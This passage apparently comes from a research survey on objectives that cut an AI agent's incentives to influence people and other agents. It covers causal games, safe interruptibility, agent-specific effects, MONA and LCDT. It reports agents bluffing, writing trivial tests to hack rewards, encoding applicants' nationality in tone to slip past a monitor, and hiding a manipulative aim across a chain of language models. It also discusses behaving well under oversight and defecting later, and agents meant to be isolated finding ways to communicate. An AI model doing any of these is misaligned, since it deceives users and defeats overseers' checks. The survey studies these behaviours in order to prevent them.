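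The target's best policy is to attack whenever the signaller retreats. An honest signaller then averages a reward of 2.8, and one that always defends averages 2.9, so the unrestricted agent learned to bluff. When Sahbane and colleagues cut the arrow from the signal to the target's decision, bluffing no longer helped the signaller avoid an attack during training. The signaller's choice then affected only the reward of 1 for taking the suitable action, and it learned to be honest.

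The same cut made the agent useless in the second game. The target bets on a number that only the signaller can see, and the signaller earns utility only through that bet. The signaller usually benefits when the target bets correctly, but 10% of the time it would earn more from a particular wrong bet. With the arrow cut, nothing the signaller did affected its utility, so it learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues note that this type of cut stops an agent from teaching, persuading or coordinating with others as well as from deceiving them.

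Another approach, a shield, checks new policies for deception during training and rejects any that fail. The shield found the best honest policy in both games. But it needs a safe policy to start from and has to test every possible situation, which is practical only in very small environments.

Cutting at the delicate state is less restrictive than cutting between agents. The first recommender can still cooperate with the second to win loyalty, and it loses only the reward that comes from changed tastes.

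Sahbane and colleagues kept the target's policy fixed while the signaller learned. Real agents may adapt to changes in a system, but only if they know about them. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) use a version of the prisoner's dilemma to show how much it can matter who knows about a change. Normally both prisoners defect and serve two years each. Suppose the authorities decide that both will go free if both cooperate, but tell only Alice. Cooperation is now one of two reasonable choices for her, while Bob still defects. If she chooses at random, she has a 50% chance of serving five years, and the prisoners' expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5, even though the only change made a sentence more lenient.

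Mishra and colleagues also show that removing one dependency can change what other agents need to take into account. In their job-market example, a firm sees whether applicants went to university but not whether they work hard. If the designers hide applicants' education from the firm, its best hiring policy no longer depends on how applicants decide whether to go to university.

A path-specific cut changes only the model that scores the first agent, so the second company may never learn of it. But it can observe how the first recommender behaves, and its own system may adapt. The designers would then evaluate posts with an outdated rule for $B_1$. Holding Z at its default would still remove the gain from changing tastes, but any forecast of the real change in tastes would be wrong.

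### Learning from another agent's interruptions

A safeguard can fail when agents adapt to one another, even if every agent has it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) studies interruptions, in which a person temporarily takes control of a learning agent. Designers want the agent to learn its task without learning to avoid interruptions.

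In one example, two self-driving cars are on a narrow road. Each car earns reward for reaching its destination quickly and loses some if it gets too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes control and brakes, which slows both cars. Bob, in the car behind, never takes control of his. When Bob's car is very close, Adam doesn't brake because he is afraid of a collision.

Bob's car can therefore go faster overall if it accepts the small penalty for following too closely. Adam can still take control of his own car, but he is afraid to brake, even on a snowy road. This influence on him comes from Bob's car, which nobody has interrupted. El Mhamdi and colleagues say that giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for a single agent would not solve this.

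The earlier definition of safe interruptibility, by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, requires an agent to learn the policy that would be best if interruptions stopped. With several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and learning may never settle down. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility by how agents learn at each step. Let $\theta_t$ be the probability that an agent obeys when someone tries to interrupt it at step t. The definition has two conditions:

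- $\theta_t$ can rise towards 1 while the agents still try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often.
- Given the current state, the action and the agents' current estimates, interruptions do not affect what an agent learns from a step.

If $Q^{(i)}_t$ is agent i's table of estimated values, the second condition is

$$P(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} \mid Q^{(1)}_t, \dots, Q^{(m)}_t, s_t, a_t, \theta) = P(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} \mid Q^{(1)}_t, \dots, Q^{(m)}_t, s_t, a_t)$$

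Agents can meet the first condition by reducing their random exploration very slowly. The second depends partly on the learning rule. Q-learning is what El Mhamdi and colleagues call a neutral rule, because its update uses only the state, action, reward and next state. Sarsa in its usual form isn't neutral, because its update also uses the agent's next action, which may have come from an interruption.

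The second condition also depends on what $a_t$ includes. Joint action learners observe what every agent did and estimate a value for each combination of actions. Given the combination, the reward and the next state don't depend on whether an agent chose its action or a person imposed it. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint action learners with a neutral rule and enough exploration satisfy the definition. In the car example, Bob's car would attribute a slow stretch to the braking of Adam's car.

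Independent learners estimate values only for their own actions, and the same rule and exploration do not protect them. In the counterexample, agents a and b each choose 0 or 1 and both earn 1 if their choices match. An interruption makes a choose 0 and makes b choose 1. If b currently prefers 1, it chooses 0 only when it is exploring at random and nobody interrupts it. With an exploration rate of $\epsilon$, the probability that a earns a reward by choosing 0 is

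$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-\theta_t)$$

This depends on $\theta_t$, so interruptions of b change what a learns. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the estimates would tend towards these values for as long as b preferred 1:

| How agent a learns | Estimated value with no interruptions | Estimated value with $\theta_t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Joint action learner, both choosing 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent learner, choosing 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
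| Independent learner that discards interrupted steps | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last row shows El Mhamdi and colleagues' solution, which they call pruning. If any agent is interrupted during a step, every agent receives a signal at the end of the step and discards that step before learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that pruning restores dynamic safe interruptibility for independent learners.

Pruning works only if the interruption doesn't depend on how the step turns out. If operators marked every step that ended in a crash as interrupted, the agents would discard those steps and learn that crashes never happen. El Mhamdi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the decision to interrupt comes before the outcome and depends only on what the operator can already see.

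Joint action learning avoids this problem but can need very large tables. With ten agents and five actions each, a table needs almost 10 million entries for every state, compared with 50 per state for all ten independent learners combined. An agent that chooses its actions by predicting the others' strategies may also become sensitive to interruptions again, because interruptions affect those strategies.

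Neither method guarantees that the agents end up behaving as they would have without interruptions. Interruptions still determine which situations the agents encounter most often, which can favour one stable outcome when several are possible. The proofs also cover tables of values, not neural networks, which might learn too much from the states that interruptions lead to.

The definition applies to every agent in the system. If Adam's car discarded interrupted steps and Bob's did not, Bob's car could still learn to follow too closely.

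### Measuring influence that passes through others

Designers may want to know how much of an action's effect depends on other agents' reactions. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A clinician sees each recommendation and can override it. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient died, but the patient would probably have survived if the AI had recommended treatment E. E may be the better treatment, or recommending E might only have prompted the clinician to override it with a different treatment.

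The agent-specific effect measures the part that passes through the clinician. It uses three parallel worlds:

1. The AI recommends E, and everyone responds as they normally would. This world supplies the clinician's later actions.
2. The AI recommends C, and everyone again responds normally. This world supplies the AI's later actions.
3. The AI recommends C, but the clinician acts as in the first world and the AI continues as in the second.

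The effect is the difference in outcome between the third world and the second. In symbols, if a is the action of interest, a* is the reference action and I is the set of later actions imposed in the third world, the effect on the probability of outcome y is

$$\mathrm{ASE}_{a,a^*}(y) = P(y_{a^*})_{M^{do(I)}} - P(y_{a^*})_M$$

The same calculation applies to the two recommenders. The new posts lead the second system to set $B_1 = 0.8$. In the third world, the first recommender shows its usual posts both today and tomorrow, but the second system still sets $B_1 = 0.8$. Tastes move by 0.4 and the reward is 0.8, the gain that remained when the designers cut only their own recommender's routes.

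A path-specific effect would also give 0.8 here, because the second system acts only once. This measure can fail when the agents keep responding to one another. Triantafyllou and colleagues give the example of a clinician who ignores the AI's recommendations and takes over whenever the patient is in critical condition. If the patient is stable at first, the clinician lets the treatment go ahead. Treatments C and E may then lead to different conditions at the next step, and the clinician may take over after one but not the other.

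To measure the effect through the clinician with a path-specific effect, one would remove the arrow from the first treatment to the patient's next condition, so that the treatment's own benefit isn't counted, and keep the AI's later recommendations unchanged. The first recommendation could then reach the clinician only directly, and this clinician ignores it. The path-specific effect is therefore always 0, even though the recommendation influences what the clinician does later.

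Restoring the arrow creates the opposite problem, because the measure then includes the treatment's own benefit and can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides the AI.

No other choice of arrows solves this in general, because the patient's condition after the first step may need three values at once. The clinician must respond to the condition that would have followed E, and the AI to the condition that followed C. The outcome must develop from a third condition, in which the AI recommended C but the clinician acted as they would have after E. A path-specific effect allows each variable only two values, one old and one new. Triantafyllou and colleagues define a broader type of effect with an additional set of arrows, which can express both measures.

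### What the measurement assumes

Agent-specific effects share the recanting-witness problem of path-specific effects, so experiments cannot identify them in general if the outcome comes more than one step after the action. Triantafyllou and colleagues add an assumption called noise monotonicity. Each variable depends on its causes and a random term, and its possible values are assumed to have a fixed order in which a higher random term never produces a lower value, whatever its causes are.

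In the earlier example of a site with two types of post, this assumption would rule out the model in which some users return only after type 1 and the rest only after type 0, because the order of the users would have to reverse between the two types. That leaves the model in which nobody returns only after type 1.

Observed data can't be used to check whether this assumption is the right choice. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that for any multi-agent decision process, some model satisfies the assumption and produces the same observed behaviour. The assumption therefore always fits the data, even when it gives the wrong answer about what would have happened.

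The researchers tested how much the order matters in a simulation of six agents moving through a network, where they knew the true model. Using the wrong order could cause large errors, though completely reversing the correct order caused relatively small ones. The estimates remained fairly accurate when the researchers' figures for the agents' policies were off by a few percentage points.

In their sepsis simulator, the AI chose among eight treatments each round and aimed to keep the patient alive for 20 rounds or until an earlier discharge. The researchers trained the AI on slightly inaccurate probabilities so that the simulated clinician would have reason to disagree with it. They also varied the clinician's trust in the AI, which determined how often the clinician overrode it.

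Triantafyllou and colleagues then examined cases where treatment had failed. They found 9,197 alternative actions, by the AI or the clinician, that would each have raised the chance of avoiding the failure by at least 0.8. At a trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI's alternative actions would have had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. In those cases, changing only the clinician's responses would have given the patient most of the benefit.

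The average effect through the clinician decreased as trust increased and reached 0 when the clinician always followed the AI, but the path-specific version was still positive then. The true causal model was unknown in this simulator, but the pattern held for five other randomly chosen sets of orders. The clinician was also simulated, so the percentages don't measure how often real doctors' reactions account for the effect of an AI's advice.

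### Dividing an effect between agents and states

A later paper divides the whole effect of an action into a part that passes through agents and a part that passes through the state of the world. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that

$$\text{total effect} = \text{effect through all agents} - \text{reverse state-specific effect}$$

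The effect through all agents is what happens if the original action stays the same but every agent later acts as it would have after the alternative action. To find the reverse state-specific effect, we start from the world with the alternative action and remove the action's direct influence on the state, but keep the agents acting as they did in that world.

For the two recommenders, the total effect of the new posts is 4.2. If the first recommender shows its usual posts today but both systems later act as they would have if it had shown the new ones, tastes move by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 and the reward is 1.4. Removing the direct influence on the state therefore lowers the reward by 2.8, from 4.2 to 1.4. The remaining 1.4, a third of the total effect, passes through later decisions.

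The minus sign is necessary because the two parts can interact. Because this example is linear, changing the state but keeping every later decision the same would also give an effect of 2.8. In a grid world with several agents, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that this simpler measure and the effect through agents did not add up to the total effect.

In one sepsis case, the patient would have had an 82% chance of successful treatment if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given a drug to raise blood pressure instead of using mechanical ventilation. Of this effect, 0.374 (45.6%) passed through later decisions by the clinician and the AI, and the other 0.446 (54.4%) through the patient's condition.

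Dividing the first part between the clinician and the AI takes another step, because their separate effects may not add up to their joint effect either. If the patient recovers only when both respond differently, each has an effect of 0 alone, but their joint effect is large. Across 8,728 alternative actions, the sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by up to 95%.

Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages how much each agent contributes when it is added to the calculation, over every order in which the agents could be added. In the example where both responses are necessary, each agent would get half the joint effect.

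They suggest using these shares to assign responsibility. In the sepsis case, the clinician could have predicted how the override would affect the patient, but perhaps not how the AI would respond to it. Leaving out the AI's share would give the clinician 73.5% of the blame instead of all of it.

The grid-world experiment shows that the method misses the influence of agents that act only by sending messages. A language model acted as a planner and told two other agents which objects to collect and where to deliver them. When the researchers made one of those agents pick up a different object, the planner changed its instructions, but the method attributed none of the effect to the planner. The calculation sets the other agents' actions directly, so the planner's instructions cannot change them. The method would therefore also assign nothing to a chatbot that changed the outcome only by persuading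 another agent.

### A hidden aim passed between language models

In systems built from several language models, the models often work by sending each other messages. *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice* (Li, 2026) tested whether a hidden aim could pass through a chain of models to one that never saw the original instruction.

Li wrote 25 fictional choices between two options, such as two language courses. Each option was better in one respect, and the user said that both respects mattered equally. The system had a hidden objective to steer the user towards one option, and was allowed to use concealment, invented drawbacks and false urgency. All calls used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol.

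On the direct path, one call received both the user's question and the hidden objective, and wrote the reply. The mediated path had three calls:

1. The first received the question and the objective, and produced an emotional state and a motivation.
2. The second received only the motivation and rewrote it to respect truthfulness and the user's autonomy.
3. The third received the question, the emotional state and the rewritten intention, and wrote the reply.

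Li ran each choice with each option as the hidden target, five times on each path, for 500 replies in total. Switching the target meant that a general preference for one option would not look like obedience to the objective. The net score is the share of replies recommending the target minus the share recommending the other option.

| Path | Recommended the target | Recommended the other option | Made no overall choice | Net score |
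|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 14.8% | 30.4% | 54.8% | −0.156 |
| Mediated | 26.0% | 6.4% | 67.6% | 0.196 |

The difference in net score was 0.352 (95% interval 0.256 to 0.448), and it was positive for 22 of the 25 choices. About two-thirds of the difference came from fewer recommendations against the target. Most mediated replies still made no recommendation, so the chain did not reliably carry out the hidden objective.

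One recorded example shows how the aim could survive the rewriting. The target was a course with more practice drills and fewer live sessions. The first call produced a plan to play down the smaller number of live sessions. The second replaced that tactic with a requirement to disclose this difference, but kept the instruction to recommend the course strongly. The third produced a recommendation that mentioned the course had fewer live sessions.

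The model may have recognised the manipulative instruction on the direct path and steered away from it, but Li did not test this explanation. The two paths also differed in their prompts, number of calls and amount of computation, so the experiment can't show that the rewriting caused the difference in results. The experiment used one model and no real users, and the people or systems that classified the replies may have known which option was the target.

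Even so, the results are a reason to test a whole chain of models instead of assuming the final model is neutral because it never saw the objective. Designers also need to know which systems can affect one another. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had found a way to communicate. If the first recommender's designers wrongly believed it was isolated from the second, they would expect the new posts to shift tastes by 1.2, but the real shift would be 1.6.

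## Objectives that cut influence over later steps and other agents

A path-specific objective works only if its designers know which parts of the world are delicate and what can affect them. Two other designs need less of this knowledge because they cut more influence from the objective. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) gives an agent no credit for rewards that arrive after its current step. Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) makes an agent choose as if its action could not affect any other decision, including its own later ones.

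### Approval in place of later rewards

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking. An agent hacks its reward when it scores highly through behaviour its designers would not want. A multi-step hack works only if the agent takes at least two steps. For example, a coding agent might write tests that are easy to pass, then write bad code that passes them.

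Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its present reward plus the rewards it expects later:

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

MONA replaces the sum of later rewards with an overseer's opinion of the action:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and the approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to start a long plan, but only if the overseer expects its first step to be useful.

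MONA doesn't mark any part of the world as delicate, so it protects a user's tastes only as well as the overseer does. In the original linear example, new posts produce loyalty worth 1 and a change in tastes worth another 2.4. None of this reward arrives immediately, so under MONA the posts' score is whatever approval they receive. An overseer who cares only about loyalty might give them 1, the same value as under the path-specific objective. An overseer who wants clicks and foresees the change in tastes might give them 3.4, the same value as under an objective with no influence cut.

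### What counts as a step

A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response that its next choice could depend on. One dialogue turn or one web request is a natural step. MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside a single step, so step length matters a great deal.

The panda recommender from the beginning shows why. It chooses five posts in advance, which makes the whole sequence one step. If its only reward is the total number of clicks, it still chooses the panda posts under MONA. If the recommender instead chose one post at a time and earned a reward for each click, a first cat post would score 0.5 and a first panda post 0.4, so it would show cats. The user's opinion of pandas would stay the same.

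Farquhar, Varma and colleagues advise keeping each step too short, by a safe margin, for the agent to do unacceptable harm. They admit that a safe length is hard to know for a very capable system. Shorter steps also leave more of the planning to the overseer.

### Which incentives the theorem removes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues use the graphical test for control incentives to compare the two training methods. In their diagram, $s_i$ is the state that the action $a_i$ produces. Their Theorem 3.1 lists what the agent has a control incentive over when it chooses that action:

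| Training method | Incentive over | No incentive over |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | $s_i, \dots, s_T$ and $r_i, \dots, r_T$ | None of these |
| MONA | $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$ | $s_{i+1}, \dots, s_T$ and $r_{i+1}, \dots, r_T$ |

In a diagram of ordinary training, a path runs from the action through each later state to that state's reward. In MONA's diagram, the only utilities are the immediate reward and the approval, and no path runs from a later state to either.

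Unlike a path-specific objective, MONA drops the later rewards entirely. This removes the incentive to influence later tastes, and nobody has to draw the paths by which posts affect those tastes.

The agent still has an incentive to influence its own approval, and it may gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The theorem also assumes that no arrow runs from later states to the approval. If the overseer waits to see what happens before approving, that arrow exists and the result no longer holds.

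### Easy tests and coded summaries

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In each one, both methods used the same reward signals but differed in whether later rewards affected earlier actions.

In two of the environments, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and each episode had two steps. In the coding environment, the agent first wrote ten tests for a programming problem. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions did not mention coverage. The agent then wrote code and earned a reward for passing its own tests. This reward had ten times the weight of the reward for the tests themselves.

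After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The pattern held across ten random seeds.

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asked Lindner, one of the paper's authors, why MONA didn't also lead to trivial tests, since those tests were correct. Lindner thought the scoring model probably gave more thorough tests higher scores despite its instructions. If it had given every correct test the same score, MONA would not have trained the agent to prefer either kind. The result therefore depends partly on the overseer rating the first step of a hack at least slightly below honest work.

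The other language-model environment used invented loan applications. The correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and the applicant's nationality in all of them. The agent summarized the application, and a monitor penalized any reference to nationality. The agent then saw only its own summary and accepted or rejected the applicant, earning a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. An agent that uses only cash flow can average a reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

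The MONA agent scored close to this limit. The ordinary agent exceeded it while receiving almost no penalties from the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raised doubts about the same finances when the applicant was English.

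The experiment is better evidence that a later reward can shape an earlier message than that monitoring teaches an agent to hide information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalizing them, and the agent still conveyed it through tone. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training.

### Blocking the camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid based on an example by Stuart Armstrong. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

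Here the researchers varied the agent's horizon, the number of steps of later reward it took into account. The agent did not learn to block the camera with a horizon of one step, which is MONA, but it did with a long enough horizon. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, the hack appeared only at longer horizons.

The approval came from a policy that pushes in only one box. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though some horizons still gave good performance without the hack. Random errors are a mild test, as Lindner acknowledged to Filan, because they don't consistently favour any one hack. A human overseer might make the same mistake every time.

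MONA also works on an agent that already knows the hack. When the researchers started with a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA trained it to push in a single box instead.

### How outcomes return through approval

An overseer could judge an action more accurately by checking what it leads to, but this can bring back the incentive to influence later steps that MONA removed. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested this with the loan applications. They had a frozen model, which was no longer learning, read each summary and make the loan decision. They then used the reward for that decision as approval for the summary.

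The frozen model made the decision, so the agent could no longer coordinate with its later self and learned to influence the frozen model instead. It again conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on nationality. The optimization was still myopic, but the approval now included the later result.

In the recommender example, an overseer might simulate the next two days and approve the new posts according to the reward they earned. An accurate simulation would give a reward of 3.4, including the full 2.4 from the change in tastes.

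Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe six ways to set approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer sets approval | What the agent may still gain from |
|---|---|
| Predicts how the action would help the overseer finish the task | Few hacks, but also few plans beyond the overseer's own ability |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Plans that the overseer wrongly expects to go well |
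| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the predictor foresees but does not report as unwanted |
| Finishes the task, in simulation or reality, and uses the result | Hacks that the agent can lead the overseer to complete |
| Lets the AI finish the task in simulation | Any hack that works in the simulation |
| Lets the AI finish the real task | Everything that ordinary training rewards |

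The main language-model experiments used the second method, and the frozen model is a case of the fourth.

A prediction can bring outcomes back into an agent's objective even if nobody observes or simulates them. Filan argued that the danger comes from an overseer who can foresee a good result but not how the agent will get it. An overseer who didn't foresee the result would have no reason to approve, and one who understood the method would object to it. Lindner expected this intermediate case to be uncommon when people judge plans themselves, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it.

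Filan's example is an agent that sets up another optimizer, such as a program or a company. The overseer can check the optimizer's goal and expect it to succeed without knowing what it will do. Lindner replied that approving the optimizer on this basis brings the later outcome into the present reward, but had no general way to prevent that. The overseer could refuse to approve any new optimizer, but Filan doubted that people could always recognize one.

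The helper program from the section on subagents fits this description. If the overseer approves a click-seeking helper because it will probably increase clicks, MONA rewards the recommender for building it.

### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy the researchers had trained on the reward they really wanted. Designers of a real system would not have such a policy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested what happens when a learned model supplies the approval instead.

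Heath first checked the original comparison using the MONA researchers' released results, without repeating the full neural-network training. Heath then trained two classifiers on recorded episodes, one to estimate the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour and the other to estimate the probability that it belonged to a hack, and used the difference between the two probabilities as approval.

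| Training | Episodes with the hack | Episodes with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (released results) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with approval from the trusted policy (released results) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is only weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because that agent trained for 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million. An agent that rarely pushes one box into the hole may also be unable to block the camera and push in two. Heath also ran most settings only once, and notes that longer training might improve the intended behaviour or bring back the hack.

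### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA can outperform its overseer, because judging a plan is often easier than inventing one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward an expert would earn after the agent's action, an agent that perfectly optimizes the MONA objective earns at least as much as the expert. If approval equals the future reward of the best possible policy, the agent is also optimal.

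The second result also shows the danger of accurate approval. If the reward function is flawed, the policy that earns the most reward may be a hack, and approval that perfectly predicted this policy's reward would train the agent to carry it out.

With ordinary human approval, the agent loses good plans that its overseer cannot recognize as good. The researchers' example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised expert players and turned out to be excellent. Filan thinks the example overstates the loss, since the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He proposed training a Go program on the judgment of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpassed that amateur. This would give a clearer estimate of the loss than the existing experiments, where the reward was deliberately flawed and optimizing it less improved the real result.

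Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also called *MONA*, set out three limits:

- The agent can still hack its reward within one step. The coding agent sometimes wrote a separate rule for each test instead of solving the problem, and a penalty on long code was what discouraged this.
- The agent will usually earn less of the reward that its designers measure. They may think it is worse unless they have a separate, more reliable test.
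- There is no guarantee against multi-step hacks. The steps of a hack might each look best to the overseer. An agent might also have acquired goals of its own in training and take a single action that commits its later selves to them.

The last possibility matters for any attempt to cut influence on later selves. MONA removes the reward for actions that exert that influence, but an agent that has a goal other than reward may take them anyway.

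A longer horizon doesn't always make an agent better at its task. In one constructed example, one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead chooses the first path and ends with a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares two-step totals of −9 and 9, chooses the second path and ends with −91. Because of cases like this, the researchers could not prove that a given horizon rules out a given class of hacks.

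MONA's developers designed it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. In early 2025, they did not recommend it for the systems that existed then.

### Treating other decisions as fixed

LCDT changes how an agent makes decisions, not how its designers reward it. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger (2021) wanted a rule that would give an agent no reason to deceive anyone. Deception is hard to define, so they ruled out the broader category of acting to influence another agent's decision.

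They start from causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action with the best causal consequences. An LCDT agent does the same after altering its causal diagram:

1. It finds every path from its present decision to any other decision, including its own later ones.
2. It removes the last arrow in each of those paths.
3. It fills in the missing input with a fixed prior, which is a set of probabilities for its own present action.

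If p(a) is the prior probability of action a, the agent assigns another decision D the distribution

$$\tilde P(D=d) = \sum_a p(a)\,P(D=d \mid a)$$

and uses it whichever action it is considering. The cut applies only while the agent chooses. When it learns about the world, it can still learn that its actions affect people.

Suppose an agent wants a door open, and a person will open it with probability 0.9 if the agent asks and 0.1 if it doesn't (these numbers are invented). With a prior of 0.5 for asking, the agent assumes that the person will open the door with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 whether or not it asks. Asking therefore appears useless, and the agent won't ask if doing so takes any effort.

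### The iterated imitation problem

Shimi and Hubinger test the rule on a problem where an agent gains by failing on purpose. In each round, the agent and a person choose between two actions, and the agent earns a reward if the choices match. In every round but the last, the agent knows what the person will do. In the last round, the person copies the agent if their choices have never matched, and otherwise chooses at random.

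Suppose there are four rounds, a match is worth 1 in each of the first three, and a match in the last is worth 10. (These values are also invented.)

| Plan | First three rounds | Last round, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the person | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Fail deliberately until the last round | 0 | 10 | 10 |

An agent using ordinary causal decision theory deliberately fails three times so that the person will copy it. An LCDT agent decides using a model with no arrows from its early choices to the person's last decision. In that model, its own later decisions don't respond to its present choice either. The reward it expects from later rounds, c, is therefore the same whatever it does now, so matching in the first round is worth 1 + c and failing is worth c. The same is true in the second and third rounds, so the agent matches in all three. In the last round, it is indifferent.

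This works only if the cut is complete. Shimi and Hubinger considered a version that lets influence pass through one other decision before the cut applies, and even that version deliberately fails the first rounds.

In another of their problems, an agent cannot tell whether it is in training, where an overseer is watching, or in use. It could behave well until it is probably in use, then do something its designers don't want. An LCDT agent does the unwanted thing at the first opportunity because it sees no benefit in misleading the overseer. Shimi and Hubinger count this as a success, since designers can correct behaviour they see in training.

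### What an LCDT agent cannot do

An LCDT agent believes it cannot affect anyone's decisions, so it cannot teach, persuade or request anything. It also assumes that a person's verdict will be the same whatever it does. If it tried to maximize human approval, it would therefore be indifferent between all its actions, unless a fixed formula computed the approval and the diagram didn't label that formula as an agent. This makes LCDT hard to combine with MONA.

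Shimi and Hubinger therefore propose a narrower use, in which the agent imitates some other process. Their main candidate is HCH, an imagined person who can answer questions by consulting copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. The agent is rewarded for giving the answer HCH would give, which requires predicting decisions but not influencing them. A good imitator will answer deceptively if HCH would.

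LCDT also allows some long-term plans. An agent could start building a factory because, under its prior, its later self will probably finish the work. It is trying to leave the world in a state where the later self's decision achieves more, without trying to change that decision.

LCDT's effect on the two recommenders depends on where decisions appear in the diagram. The new posts are worth 4.2 with no cuts. LCDT removes the arrows from loyalty to tomorrow's posts and to the second company's system, which lowers that value by 0.6 and 0.8. The remaining 2.8 includes 1.8 from changing tastes, because tastes are not a decision and LCDT keeps the arrows into them.

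If the designers also draw each click as the user's decision and reward the agent for clicks, the agent assumes that no post can affect clicks. It then has no reason to change the user's tastes or to choose good posts.

### Labelling agents correctly

Every guarantee depends on the diagram marking the right variables as decisions. If an LCDT agent's model represents a person as a collection of smaller parts, none of which looks like an agent, it would cut none of its influence over that person and could manipulate them freely. One commenter on the post imagined the agent concluding that it could never influence a person, but that certain inputs to a biological neural network had useful results.

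Shimi and Hubinger suggest that large language models may already represent agents as a distinct concept, because so much text depends on that concept. They also suggest training the system to copy people's habit of seeing agency everywhere, so that it would err on the side of labeling too many things as agents. Too many labels would make the system less useful, however, because each one leaves it with one less thing to act on.

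Even a perfect diagram of today's agents would leave out any agents the system might create. If the recommender's helper counts as an agent, LCDT assumes that building it will have no effect through its decisions. Building the helper lowers the objective by 0.5, so it is then worth −0.5 whether it would change tastes or only earn loyalty. The loyalty helper was worth 0.5 under the path-specific objective, so using LCDT means losing a useful tool. If the diagram treats the helper as an ordinary program, a helper that changes tastes is worth 1.9, the same as with no cut.

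A commenter argued that an LCDT agent might also create agents as a side effect of some other task, and would have no reason to avoid this because it is indifferent to its influence on them. Hubinger agreed that agents arising inside the system's own simulations were a real concern, and thought the solution would require a better way of dividing a computation into parts.

### Objections to the cut

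Koen Holtman, who had developed similar designs, pointed out in the comments that LCDT belongs with earlier work on causal influence diagrams. Holtman agreed that LCDT removes incentives to control people's decisions but doubted that it removes every incentive to deceive.

In Holtman's example, the agent is a footballer about to shoot. It is stronger on its left side, so the goalkeeper expects a shot to the left and moves that way. The agent then does best by shooting right. Holtman considered this a form of deception and suggested a random prior, which would stop the agent from exploiting what the goalkeeper expects.

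The reply was that the goalkeeper moves before seeing the shot, so no arrow runs from the agent's decision to the goalkeeper's. LCDT therefore has nothing to cut, and the prior plays no part. Holtman accepted this and said the example would need repeated shots, with a goalkeeper who learned from earlier ones. Another objection in the reply was that an unexpected shot is not deceptive, because the shot openly shows what the agent wants. Holtman's worry about the prior still applies to the repeated version, because Shimi and Hubinger do not specify how to choose a prior.

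Another commenter found that an agent can control the result of a decision without affecting the decision itself. For example, a person is about to press button A or button B, and the agent swaps the wires behind the buttons. The person presses the button they would have pressed anyway but gets the other result. LCDT removes the arrow from the agent to the person's choice, but not the arrow from the agent to the wiring.

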